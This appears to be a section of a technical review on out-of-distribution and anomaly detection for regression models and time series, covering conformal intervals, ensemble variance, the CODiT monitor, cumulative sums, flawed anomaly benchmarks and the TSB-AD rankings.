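Errors in regression vary in size, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. If the car ahead is 20 metres away, an estimate of 21 metres is probably harmless, but an estimate of 45 could cause a crash. Experiments on regression therefore measure how large the errors become on unfamiliar inputs and test whether anything warns the operator about them.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unfamiliar values and changed relations

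*Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of change. Its main example is an emergency braking system that estimates the distance $y$ to the car ahead from a camera image $x$. The table illustrates three of the four kinds with this example.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
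|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, $p(x)$ | The true value for each input, $p(y \mid x)$ | It rains harder than in the training images |
| Label shift | The true values, $p(y)$ | How inputs look for each value, $p(x \mid y)$ | The car is at a distance missing from the training data |
| Label concept shift | How inputs look for each value, $p(x \mid y)$ | The true values, $p(y)$ | The car ahead is twice the usual size |
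| Concept shift | The true value for each input, $p(y \mid x)$ | The inputs, $p(x)$ | The same houses sell for 20% more than before |

Label shift is the closest counterpart in regression to a novel class, but it does not always cause errors. A regression model trained on distances of 10 and 50 metres may still estimate 30 metres correctly, whereas a classifier is always wrong about a class it has no label for.

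Readings can be ordinary individually but anomalous in combination, as with brightness and edges in an image. An example is high pressure at a low temperature in a sealed tank. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) built simple artificial tests to check whether a monitor can learn such relations.

No monitor that uses only the inputs can detect concept shift. Suppose a model estimates house prices from size, age and location, and all prices rise by 20%. The houses are the same as before, so the network's activations and outputs are too. Any score computed from them has the same distribution before and after the rise, so its AUROC is 50%.

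The change is detectable only from the true prices. In forecasting, the true value is available soon after each prediction, but when a model predicts a bearing's remaining life, it may not be available for months. Cai and colleagues define concept shift but do not test for it.

### Why a single number carries no confidence

An ordinary regressor outputs only its estimate, without the label probabilities that a classifier provides. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) point out in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* that this leaves the model without any measure of uncertainty. For example, an estimate of 20 metres looks the same whether the image was clear or black.

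A common remedy is to have the network output a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its estimate $\mu$. Training then minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the estimate is off by 2 metres, the squared error is 4. The loss is 2.00 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. Training therefore moves the variance towards the typical squared error, but only for the kinds of input in the training data.

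Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, a)$ for an input $a$. Each unit is either off or passes its input on unchanged, so the network's output is made up of straight pieces. Far enough from the training data in any direction, no more units switch on or off, and the output continues in a straight line.

For example, suppose a network has learned the function $3\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$ from inputs between 0 and 2. Its output is 4 at an input of 2 and rises by 1 for each further unit, so at an input of 100 it is 102, even if the true value levelled off at 4. Krumbiegel and colleagues describe the error on inputs outside the training domain as potentially unbounded.

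The predicted variance comes from the same network as the estimate, so it is no more trustworthy away from the training data. In an appendix to *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) trained a small ReLU network on noisy points along a sine curve. Away from those points, the estimate followed a straight line and the variance fell sharply, so the network became more confident where it had no data. When they expressed the network's two outputs in a different mathematical form, the estimate levelled off and the variance stayed roughly constant. A constant variance is safer than a falling one, but it still gives no warning that an input is far from the training data. The experiment used one small network, so other designs may behave differently.

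### Ensemble variance

An ensemble provides a warning that doesn't depend on any one network's variance. Each of the $M$ members outputs an estimate $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The combined estimate is the average $\hat{\mu}$, and the combined variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \hat{\mu})^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2.$$

The left-hand sum measures how much the members disagree, and the right-hand sum is the average of the variances they predict. Suppose three members estimate a distance of 10, 14 and 18 metres, each with a variance of 1. The squared differences from their mean of 14 are 16, 0 and 16, which average 10.7. Adding the average predicted variance of 1 gives a total variance of 11.7.

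If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval extending 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate should contain the true value 90% of the time. For this ensemble, the interval runs from 8.4 to 19.6 metres. A single member's interval would have extended only 1.6 metres on either side of its estimate.

Straight-line extrapolation can make disagreement more useful. If the slopes of two members differ by 0.2, their estimates move 2 units apart over a distance of 10 and 20 units over a distance of 100. However, the members can share a slope because they have the same design and training data.

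### Conformal intervals and exchangeability

The ensemble's interval is only as good as its variance. Conformal prediction, which engineers also use to set safety margins around a detector's boxes, instead takes the width from errors the model has actually made:

1. Set aside some labelled examples, say 99, and train the model on the rest.
2. Run the model on the 99 calibration examples and record the size of each error.
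3. Sort the errors and call the 90th smallest $q$.
4. For each new input, output the interval from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$, where $f(x)$ is the model's estimate.

If $q$ is 4 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes an interval from 16 to 24. The method guarantees that at least 90% of such intervals contain the true value on average, provided that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. The argument works for any model, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

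This basic version gives every input an equally wide interval, so it is not a monitor. Engineers can combine it with an ensemble by widening or narrowing all the ensemble's intervals by the same amount until they cover 90% of the calibration examples. Unusual inputs can still get wider intervals after this adjustment.

Exchangeability fails when the inputs in deployment differ from the calibration examples. The errors may grow in heavy rain, for example, but $q$ stays at 4 metres. If the errors are normally distributed and double in size, coverage falls from 90% to 59%.

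Reweighting can correct for some of these changes. Suppose the calibration set has 80 dry and 20 rainy images, and the true distance is outside the interval for 2 of the dry and 8 of the rainy ones. If half the images in service are rainy, the interval will miss 2.5% of the dry and 40% of the rainy ones, and coverage drops to 79%. Engineers can give each calibration image the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{service}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

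Each dry image then counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 images and each rainy one as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Next, the engineers raise $q$ until the images outside the interval make up 10% of the total weight. If 4 rainy images and no dry ones fall outside the interval when $q$ is 7 metres, their weight is 10 out of 100, so 7 metres is the new margin. An exact version also gives the new input a weight, which makes the interval slightly wider.

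Estimating how common rain is in service, which is all the weights require, takes only unlabelled images. But if the calibration set has no snowy images, there are none to weight more heavily. Reweighting also assumes that the true value for a given input has not changed, so it cannot correct for concept shift.

### Coverage in new countries and hospitals

Gustafsson and colleagues tested how far coverage falls in practice. They assembled eight sets of small images, with one number to predict for each image, and added easier and harder variants of the two synthetic sets. They adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of validation images from the same source as the training images, then measured coverage on the test images.

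The table covers the five methods that give an interval for every image: basic conformal prediction, a network that outputs a variance, ensembles of networks with and without variance outputs, and a network trained to output the ends of the interval.

| Number to predict | Training images | Test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a synthetic microscope image | 1 to 200 cells | 1 to 200 cells | About 90% |
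| Cells in a synthetic microscope image | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | 59% for the ensemble with variances |
| Wealth of a region, from a satellite image | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts | Relaxed hearts, with larger volumes | 60–80% |
| Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, from other hospitals | Mostly 55–70% |
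| Area of buildings | Two dense American cities | Rural Europe | 81% at best |

Coverage was probably well below 59% on images with fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells. If the test images are spread evenly over the counts, about half of them show between 50 and 150 cells. Assuming that the intervals still covered 90% of those, they covered only about 27% of the rest. Coverage also fell, though slightly less, when the missing counts lay in the middle of the training range instead of at its ends. Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the difference between training and test counts in steps, and coverage dropped with each step.

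The wealth data come from PovertyMap, part of a collection called WILDS that tests models on realistic changes of place or source. Coverage dropped only mildly, to 82–89%, the same range as for brain scans, which Gustafsson and colleagues split into training and test groups without a deliberate shift. The average for the wealth data could hide much lower coverage in a single country. The images were also shrunk from 224 to 64 pixels a side, which may have made the errors and the intervals large from the start, and true values are more likely to fall inside wide intervals.

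Ensembles did best overall, but no method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets, not even the methods with a theoretical guarantee. Gustafsson and colleagues also tried rejecting images whose features were far from the training features, with a threshold that accepted 95% of validation images. These monitors did well compared with the other methods, but the intervals for accepted images were still too narrow on many datasets. An operator therefore can't assume that the interval for an accepted image is valid.

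### A braking system in simulated rain

For their braking system, Cai and colleagues used conformal methods to detect anomalies instead of setting intervals. The monitor is a variational autoencoder, which draws the compressed code for each image from a probability distribution. It works as follows:

1. The regressor estimates the distance to the car ahead.
2. The autoencoder draws ten codes for the image and rebuilds the image from each. During training, the expected distribution of the codes depends on the estimated distance, so the autoencoder learns how images and estimates go together.
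3. The monitor compares each reconstruction error with those of 3,980 calibration images. The p-value is the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. If 40 images have one, the p-value is about 0.01.
4. It combines the ten p-values into one number, $M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{10} \epsilon\, p_k^{\epsilon - 1}\, d\epsilon$. Ten p-values of 0.5 give about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give more than 100 million.
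5. A running total over successive frames triggers an alarm if the numbers stay high.

The regressor and the autoencoder were trained on 15,920 images from the driving simulator CARLA, with rain levels from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale. A variant of the monitor weights each pixel's error by how much that pixel contributed to the distance estimate. The table gives results per 50 test drives for two settings of the monitor.

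| Change | Missed, plain | Missed, weighted | False alarms, plain | False alarms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain between 30 and 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Distances of 15 to 45 metres missing from training | 11–13 | 2–3 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Car ahead twice the usual size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3–4 |

The distance error could exceed 15 metres in the rain, so those alarms were useful. However, the test did not include the hardest cases, which are drives with rain between 20 and 30, just beyond the training range.

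The monitor also caught the double-sized car, which is a more interesting success. At 40 metres, this car looks as wide in the image as a normal car at 20 metres, and the model estimated distances that were much too short. The monitor probably detected a mismatch between the car's size in the image and the rest of the scene, such as the car's position on the road.

Distances missing from the training data were the hardest to detect. A car at 30 metres differs from the training images mainly in size, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it well. Weighting the pixels improved detection a lot, but Cai and colleagues did not measure false alarms in this test, and the weighted monitor raised several in the other two tests.

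All these figures are per drive, so an alarm that comes after the car should have braked still counts as a detection. The figures therefore do not measure how many crashes the monitor would prevent.

The monitor also did much worse on a classification task with the same kind of change as the doubled car. The accuracy of a gearbox fault classifier trained at low load fell from 99.1% to 60.5% at high load. The monitor detected the high-load data with an AUROC of 58% using reconstruction error and 70% using the distance from the compressed code to the centre of the predicted class. That distance requires classes, so it is not available in regression. Perfect detection in one simulator is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would work on other machines.

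### Reading a four-digit number

Fishkov and colleagues compared uncertainty measures in a task where they could control how much an anomaly matters. They arranged four handwritten digits in a square and trained ten networks to output the four-digit number, such as 7,251 for the digits 7, 2, 5 and 1. The anomalous images had either other pictures in all four places or a handwritten letter in one place.

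The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the two parts of the ensemble variance and for their sum.

| Replacement | Average predicted variance | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four places: CIFAR-10 photographs | 83.2 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| All four places: house numbers | 92.0 | 98.7 | 97.6 |
| All four places: clothes | 80.5 | 96.6 | 90.7 |
| Thousands: letter | 70.9 | 90.3 | 79.6 |
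| Hundreds: letter | 53.3 | 58.9 | 55.0 |
| Tens: letter | 53.4 | 58.6 | 54.9 |
| Units: letter | 52.8 | 57.3 | 54.1 |

Disagreement between the networks was the best of the three measures in every test, and adding the predicted variance to it made it worse. The predicted variances mainly reflect noise in the training data, which has little to do with whether a new image resembles the training images.

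The position of the letter mattered more than the choice of measure. A letter in the thousands place can change the output by thousands, and the ensemble usually detected it. A misread digit in the units place changes the number by at most 9, so missing that anomaly may do little harm if the operator tolerates small errors. The hundreds place is more worrying, because a misread digit there can shift the number by up to 900 and the AUROC was only 58.9%. Some letters, such as O and S, also look like digits, which limits how well any monitor can detect them.

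The ranking was different for errors on normal images. Fishkov and colleagues let the monitor reject the most uncertain predictions in seven tasks, such as counting dots or estimating how many pixels of a street image show cars. A lower score meant that this removed the largest errors more effectively. On average, disagreement (0.325) and total variance (0.327) nearly tied, and both did better than the average predicted variance (0.357). Scores varied far more between tasks than between measures. Disagreement scored 0.04 for pixels of sky and 0.69 for dots, so a good score on one regression task is little evidence of a good score on another.

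### Depth estimation and the thinner evidence for regression

There is less evidence for regression than for classification. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) notes that the standard benchmarks mainly cover classification. Its regression experiments split tables of house prices, wine ratings and artificial data at a threshold on the target, and treat one side as anomalous. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used an ImageNet classifier, rather than a regression model, to compare OOD detection in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. An engineer choosing a monitor for a regression model therefore has few rankings to consult, and most come from small images or simulations.

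Depth estimation, in which the model estimates a distance for every pixel of an ordinary photograph, is one of the more realistic tasks. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) added five uncertainty methods to DepthAnythingV2, a large pretrained depth model, and tested them on indoor scenes, city streets, household objects and aerial photographs. The methods included dropout, an ensemble that duplicates only some layers, and a network that outputs a variance.

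They found the variance output particularly promising because it gave reliable uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy or slowing the model down. This does not necessarily contradict the collapsed variance in Fishkov and colleagues' small network, since a variance can predict errors well on familiar scenes and fail on unfamiliar ones. Only one of the four datasets, the household objects, combines synthetic training images with real test photographs, so the results mostly support using the variance output in familiar conditions.

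*UfM* (2026) tests depth models on less familiar scenes, including indoor video from a collection the models had not trained on. To estimate uncertainty, it also uses the disagreement between depth estimates from different camera positions. Suppose a robot's camera estimates that a wall is 4 metres away, and the robot then moves 1 metre towards it. The new estimate should be 3 metres, so an estimate of 3.8 metres reveals an error without anyone measuring the true distance. Adding this disagreement made the uncertainty follow the actual error more closely for every method compared, including dropout and a network with a variance output.

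Comparing views requires a moving camera and a good estimate of its motion. It can also miss constant errors. If the model always adds 2 metres to the distance, it places the wall at 6 metres, then at 5 after the camera moves 1 metre closer. This change matches the camera's movement, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

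## Experiments on time series

Monitors for time series compare current inputs with earlier ones, because a sensor reading can be normal on its own and still belong to an abnormal sequence. For example, a robot can check its current input by comparing depth estimates from successive positions.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, distinguish three kinds of anomaly, and a single temperature series can contain all of them. Suppose a weather station records the air temperature every hour in a town with cold winters and warm summers:

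- A point anomaly is a reading that is unusual compared with all the others, such as 85 °C.
- A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context, which in a time series is usually the time. A reading of 2 °C is ordinary in January but anomalous in July.
- A collective anomaly is a group of readings that is unusual as a group, even if each reading is normal. If the station records exactly 12.0 °C for three days in April, every value is plausible for the month, but the real temperature would have risen by day and fallen at night.

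Fixed upper and lower limits can catch only the point anomaly. A monitor needs the usual value for the date and hour to catch the cold reading in July, and it has to examine several readings together to catch the April readings that are stuck at one value.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) describes a finer division, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2021. It treats a series as a combination of local shapes, repeating cycles and a long-term trend. Let $c$ be one of these components in a stretch of the series, and $\hat{c}$ its expected form. The stretch is anomalous if $d(c, \hat{c}) > \delta$, where $d$ measures the difference and $\delta$ is a threshold. At the weather station, the three resulting kinds could look like this:

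- Shapelet anomaly: one day the temperature jumps from its night value to its day value and back, instead of rising and falling smoothly.
- Seasonal anomaly: the daily curve keeps its shape but repeats every 20 recorded hours, perhaps because the station's clock is slow.
- Trend anomaly: the readings creep up by a tenth of a degree a day as the sensor ages.

A trend anomaly can look exactly like a real change. *Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) distinguishes anomalies from concept drift, in which values and trends change over time, gradually or abruptly. A weather station's readings may creep up because its thermometer is faulty or because the town is slowly paving the fields around it. The series alone doesn't show which has happened, so someone has to check against a second thermometer.

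### Anomalous signals and unfamiliar inputs

Research on time series covers two problems that are easy to confuse. One is finding the abnormal parts of a signal, such as irregular heartbeats in an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The other is detecting when a forecaster or classifier receives a signal unlike its training data.

Whether a signal is abnormal and whether it is unfamiliar to the model can have opposite answers. For a classifier trained on thousands of irregular heartbeats, an irregular beat is an abnormal signal but a familiar input, and the monitor should let the classifier label it. A healthy person's ECG recorded at twice the sampling rate of the training data contains nothing abnormal, but each beat is spread over twice as many readings, so the classifier may well get it wrong.

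A runtime monitor has to detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, but most of the large experiments test how well detectors find abnormal signals. Their results carry over best when the model learned only from normal operation, because abnormal signals are then unfamiliar too. Even so, most detectors train a separate model for each series and are tested only on the later part of that series. Si, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *TimeSeriesBench* that the performance of these detectors on new series was unknown, although large software systems produce new series every day.

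*TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) tested OOD methods that work with any type of data on classifiers of multivariate time series, which record several quantities at once. Most of the methods performed poorly, but those that model the network's features looked more promising.

### Forecast errors and distances between windows

A forecasting monitor predicts the next reading $\hat{x}_t$ from the previous ones and uses the squared error, $S(t) = (x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2$, as the anomaly score. It handles contextual anomalies well. For example, a reading of 2 °C on a July afternoon gets a high score because the forecast is much warmer.

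Long anomalies are harder to detect from forecast error. Suppose the readings jump from 20 to 30, stay there for a day and then return to 20, and the forecaster predicts that each reading will equal the previous one. The error is 10 at the jump, 0 for the rest of the day and 10 at the return, so the monitor catches both ends of the anomaly but scores everything between them as normal.

Window monitors instead score a stretch of readings as a whole. With hourly readings and a 24-hour window, each window is a point in a 24-dimensional space, and the feature scores used for images apply almost unchanged. A nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance to the most similar windows. Another monitor, Sub-PCA, finds a few basic curves whose combinations reproduce most windows, and scores each window by how much of it the curves fail to reproduce. If the temperature on a normal April day varies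 by 6 °C either side of 12 °C, the frozen window of constant 12.0 is about 21 units away from that day's window, although no single reading differs by more than 6 °C.

A window much longer than the anomaly dilutes it, and a much shorter one may miss the pattern. Monitors that compare windows within a series can also fail if the same fault occurs twice, because each faulty window then has a close neighbour.

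### Cumulative sums

A slow sensor drift may never produce a single large error. A cumulative sum adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Let $z_t$ be the reading at step $t$, expressed in standard deviations above its normal mean. The monitor computes

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a level $h$. The allowance $k$ is the deviation that the monitor tolerates at each step, so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up.

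Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 4, and every reading is one standard deviation too high. Each step adds 0.5 to the sum, so it reaches 4 at the eighth step. None of these readings is unusual alone, since about 16% of normally distributed readings are at least that high. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed catches readings that are too low.

Real readings scatter around the shifted level, so the delay varies. If they are independent and normally distributed, this monitor takes about 8 readings on average to notice the shift, while a monitor that flags single readings above three standard deviations takes about 44. However, the cumulative sum raises more false alarms, about one in 340 normal readings instead of one in 740. Raising $h$ to 5 reduces false alarms to about one in 930 and lengthens the average delay to only about 10 readings.

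Successive sensor readings are rarely independent. A warm hour usually follows another warm hour, so a few mild days in winter could push the sum over its limit. Engineers can reduce this problem by applying the sum to forecast errors instead of the readings.

### Drift tests on batches

If inputs arrive in large numbers, an operator can also compare a recent batch with a reference batch from the training data. A two-sample test measures how likely a difference of the observed size would be if both batches came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

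$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{reference}}(x) - F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of a batch at or below $x$. With 200 readings in each batch, a gap above roughly 0.136 occurs by chance only about 5% of the time. If 50% of the reference readings but only 35% of the recent ones are below 20 °C, the gap is at least 0.15 and the test raises an alarm.

Such a test can detect that the inputs have changed as a group, but not which predictions to reject. Three absurd readings among 200 move the curve by at most 0.015, far too little to trigger an alarm. But with 20,000 readings in each batch, the limit falls to about 0.014, and the test will detect changes too small to affect the model.

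Running many tests causes false alarms too. If a model has 20 independent inputs and the operator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The test also ignores the order of the readings, so shuffling the values in a batch would not change the result.

### CODiT

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, built a monitor that depends on order. Their motivating example is a car camera that gets stuck and repeats one image. Each frame is an ordinary picture of a street, so a monitor that scores frames separately has little to react to. CODiT works on short windows, 16 frames long in the main driving tests:

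1. Apply a randomly chosen change to the window: double its speed, shuffle it, reverse it, reverse only its second half, or leave it alone.
2. Ask a network trained on normal windows which change it was. The network's prediction error is the window's score.
3. Compare the score with those of normal calibration windows to get a p-value, as in the braking monitor of Cai and colleagues.
4. Repeat this with other random changes, 20 times in the driving tests, and combine the p-values.

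A stuck camera repeats the same frame, so shuffling or reversing the window has no effect. The network therefore cannot distinguish the changes, and its error is high.

To combine $n$ p-values, CODiT uses Fisher's method. If $t$ is their product, the combined value is

$$F = t \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{(-\log t)^i}{i!},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $F$ is below a chosen rate $\epsilon$. Five p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.73, while five of 0.1 combine to 0.011. Mild evidence that persists over several changes therefore becomes strong evidence.

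Kaur and colleagues trained CODiT on clear daytime drives from a simulator and added fog, snow or darkness to other drives with image software. These are the AUROCs in per cent, compared with two autoencoders that check single frames and a monitor that uses the apparent motion between frames:

| Change | Autoencoder | Second autoencoder | Motion | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 99.7 |
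| Snow | 53.2 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Night | 50.9 | 95.6 | 75.1 | 98.9 |

The first autoencoder monitor comes from *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which reported very few false alarms and short delays in its own simulations. In this comparison, the monitor performed close to chance. CODiT also did better than the motion monitor on stuck cameras and on real videos of skidding cars.

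Kaur and colleagues also tested CODiT on data about people's walking rhythm, to see whether it could separate healthy people from patients with nerve diseases. They replaced the changes of order used for video with frequency filters. With windows of 16 readings, CODiT's AUROC was 94.2% for Huntington's disease and 85.4% for Parkinson's, compared with 77.0% and 74.1% for a simpler monitor. For ALS, CODiT did worse than the simpler monitor, at 68.6% against 78.3%. These figures are rough because only 16 healthy people took part, five of them in the test group.

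CODiT guarantees that the chance of a false alarm on a normal window is at most $\epsilon$, provided that the calibration windows are independent and so are the p-values. To keep the calibration windows independent, Kaur and colleagues take only one from each calibration drive. The independence of the p-values is doubtful because they all come from the same window, and a slightly odd but normal window may get low p-values for every change. In a test with five p-values, the average false alarm rate still matched $\epsilon$, but the lowest rate they tried was 5%, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten windows a second.

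### Trivial and mislabelled benchmarks

Most comparisons of time series anomaly detectors used a few public datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a group that recorded data from internet servers. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argue that much of the progress on these datasets may be an illusion.

Their main complaint is that the anomalies are too easy to find. They call a problem trivial if one line of code with basic operations, such as a mean or the difference between neighbouring readings, can solve it. For instance, a line can flag every reading where

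$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > b$$

for some number $b$. One-line rules solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series (86%), and 193 of these needed only the right value of $b$. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differs from the rest of the series by orders of magnitude.

Wu and Keogh used each series' labels to search for the best settings for their one-line rules. An operator would not have those labels, so the rules are not working detectors. But the search succeeded so often that a high score on Yahoo's data is no evidence that a detector needs its complexity.

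The labels were also unreliable. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical sudden drops, but only one is labeled as an anomaly, so a detector that finds both is counted as raising a false alarm. In another series, part of a flat line is labeled as anomalous and the rest as normal.

Some series have far too many anomalies. In three of the NASA series, a single region marked as anomalous covers more than half of the test data. In others, the anomalies tend to come near the end (run-to-failure bias), so a rule that always flags the last readings does well.

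Wu and Keogh published a replacement, the UCR archive, with a single anomaly in each of its 250 series. A detector only has to mark the most likely location in each series, and its score is the share of series it gets right. This score is easy to interpret, but it cannot measure false alarms on series without anomalies.

### Point adjustment

The way researchers counted detections was a separate problem. Many papers used point adjustment because an operator may need only one alarm per incident. With this method, if a detector flags any reading in an anomalous stretch, researchers count the whole stretch as detected before they compute precision and recall.

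In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can come close to a perfect result under this rule. Suppose a series has 1,000 readings, 100 of which form one anomaly, and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. It almost certainly hits the anomaly at least once, since the chance of missing all 100 readings is below 1%. The adjustment then credits it with 100 correct readings, against about 45 false ones:

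| | Correct readings | False readings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 5 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| With adjustment | 100 | 45 | 69% | 100% | 82% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), computing precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. F1 in the example would then be 18%. Another version of the adjustment, PA%K, adjusts a stretch only if the detector has flagged at least K per cent of it.

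The choice of measure can change which methods look best. *ASTER* (2026) notes that methods with top scores after adjustment often do worse on the ordinary F1. *Zeus* (2026) still uses an adjusted F1 to report that its model ranks first on 42 series from the UCR archive.

### The design and ranking of TSB-AD

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced a larger benchmark called TSB-AD. It contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, of which 870 have one signal and 200 have several. The sources include spacecraft, heart recordings, water treatment and web services. Four people inspected the series and removed those with obvious flaws.

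They also ran detectors to check the labels, and accepted a label if at least one detector could isolate the anomaly. If none could, they looked for similar unlabelled patterns and sometimes inserted an artificial anomaly to find out whether the series was merely difficult. This removes many bad labels, but it may also favour anomalies that existing detectors can find.

The comparison covered 40 detectors, with settings chosen on separate tuning data. The main measure, VUS-PR, is based on the area under the precision-recall curve. It gives partial credit for alarms within a set distance of an anomaly's edge and averages the result over several such distances. An alarm a few readings late therefore lowers the score only slightly.

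VUS-PR also has a weakness, because a wider zone makes chance hits more likely. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes subtracting the score expected by chance and rescaling the result. If a detector scores 40% and random guessing would score 10%, the corrected value is $(0.40-0.10)/(1-0.10)$, or 33%.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random scores could still earn high values on the newer measures. For measures based on precision and recall, a single random attempt per series reached at least 90% of the best real detector's result on at most 2% of series. Reporting only the best of several random attempts sharply raised measures based on the ROC curve but hardly changed VUS-PR and PA%K. This supports Liu and Paparrizos's choice of measure.

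These are some of their average results, in per cent. PA-F1 is the F1 score after point adjustment, and a dash means the detector was not included in the test with several signals.

| Detector | Method | One signal, VUS-PR | One signal, PA-F1 | Several signals, VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | Combines basic curves | 42 | 56 | 31 (as PCA) |
| KShapeAD | Distance from typical shapes | 40 | 58 | – |
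| POLY | Fits polynomials | 39 | 53 | – |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Foundation model | 39 | 65 | – |
| CNN | Small forecasting network | 34 | 78 | 31 |
| SR | Frequency analysis | 32 | 87 | – |
| TimesFM | Foundation model | 30 | 84 | – |
| OmniAnomaly | Reconstructing network | 29 | 59 | 31 |
| AnomalyTransformer | Transformer network | 12 | 53 | 12 |

On time series with one signal, simple statistical methods score highest. Scoring with point adjustment would have put SR first and TimesFM second, and it gives AnomalyTransformer and POLY the same score, although their VUS-PR differs by a factor of three. On series with several signals, neural networks do better, but the top methods score almost the same.

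The detectors' scores varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On readings from a rotating engine disk, KShapeAD had a VUS-PR of 89% and Sub-PCA 3%. On readings from motion sensors worn by people during daily activities, KShapeAD had 33% and Sub-PCA 91%. An engineer who adopted the overall winner without testing it on similar data could end up with a detector that detects anomalies very poorly.

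TSB-AD also differs from live monitoring. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) describes an offline protocol in which researchers rescale each series using the mean and spread of the whole series. A monitor in a running machine doesn't have future readings, so it may score worse.

### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model trains on a very large collection of series and can then process a new one with little or no further training. Some, such as TimesFM and Chronos, forecast the next values, and the forecast error becomes the anomaly score. MOMENT was trained instead to fill in hidden parts of a series.

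In TSB-AD, TimesFM and Chronos were among the best detectors for single anomalous readings, but statistical methods did better on long anomalies. Liu and Paparrizos attribute this mostly to the fact that the models forecast one value at a time from a short history. On Yahoo's series, where a sudden jump often marks the anomaly, TimesFM had a VUS-PR of 81% and the statistical method KShapeAD had 55%. On one set of heart recordings, where whole beats have the wrong shape, TimesFM had 6% and KShapeAD had 82%.

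Some good results may come from testing a model on data it was trained on. MOMENT's training collection included anomaly detection datasets, so Liu and Paparrizos tested it on series that its developers had held back. The fine-tuned version's score fell from 39% to 14%, while that of KShapeAD, which has no such training, fell only from 40% to 32%. The held-back series were therefore somewhat harder, but that explains only a small part of MOMENT's drop.

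*TAB* (2025) is a newer benchmark with a similar aim. It covers 44 methods, according to *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), and contains 816 series with one signal and 214 with several, according to *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026). *Detect, Explain, Interpret* also notes that surveys agree that no detector suits every dataset.

In the same paper's comparison of published results on part of TSB-AD, the strongest non-classical method was Time-RCD, a recent foundation model. Across ten datasets in *Anlu* (2026), Time-RCD had an average rank of 2.6, compared with 8.3 for MOMENT and 9.7 for Time-MoE, another foundation model. On the UCR archive, its F1 was 41% and MOMENT's was 13%. These results suggest that foundation models have improved since 2024, though an F1 of 41% still means many missed anomalies or many false alarms.

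Anomalies in industrial systems with many sensors remain difficult to detect. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applied a model for single signals to data from such systems without further training. The forecast error reliably peaked at the edges of anomalies, as in the example of the jump from 20 to 30. The paper concludes that the model is better suited to finding when a signal changes than to marking everything in between.

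## Experiments on text and language models

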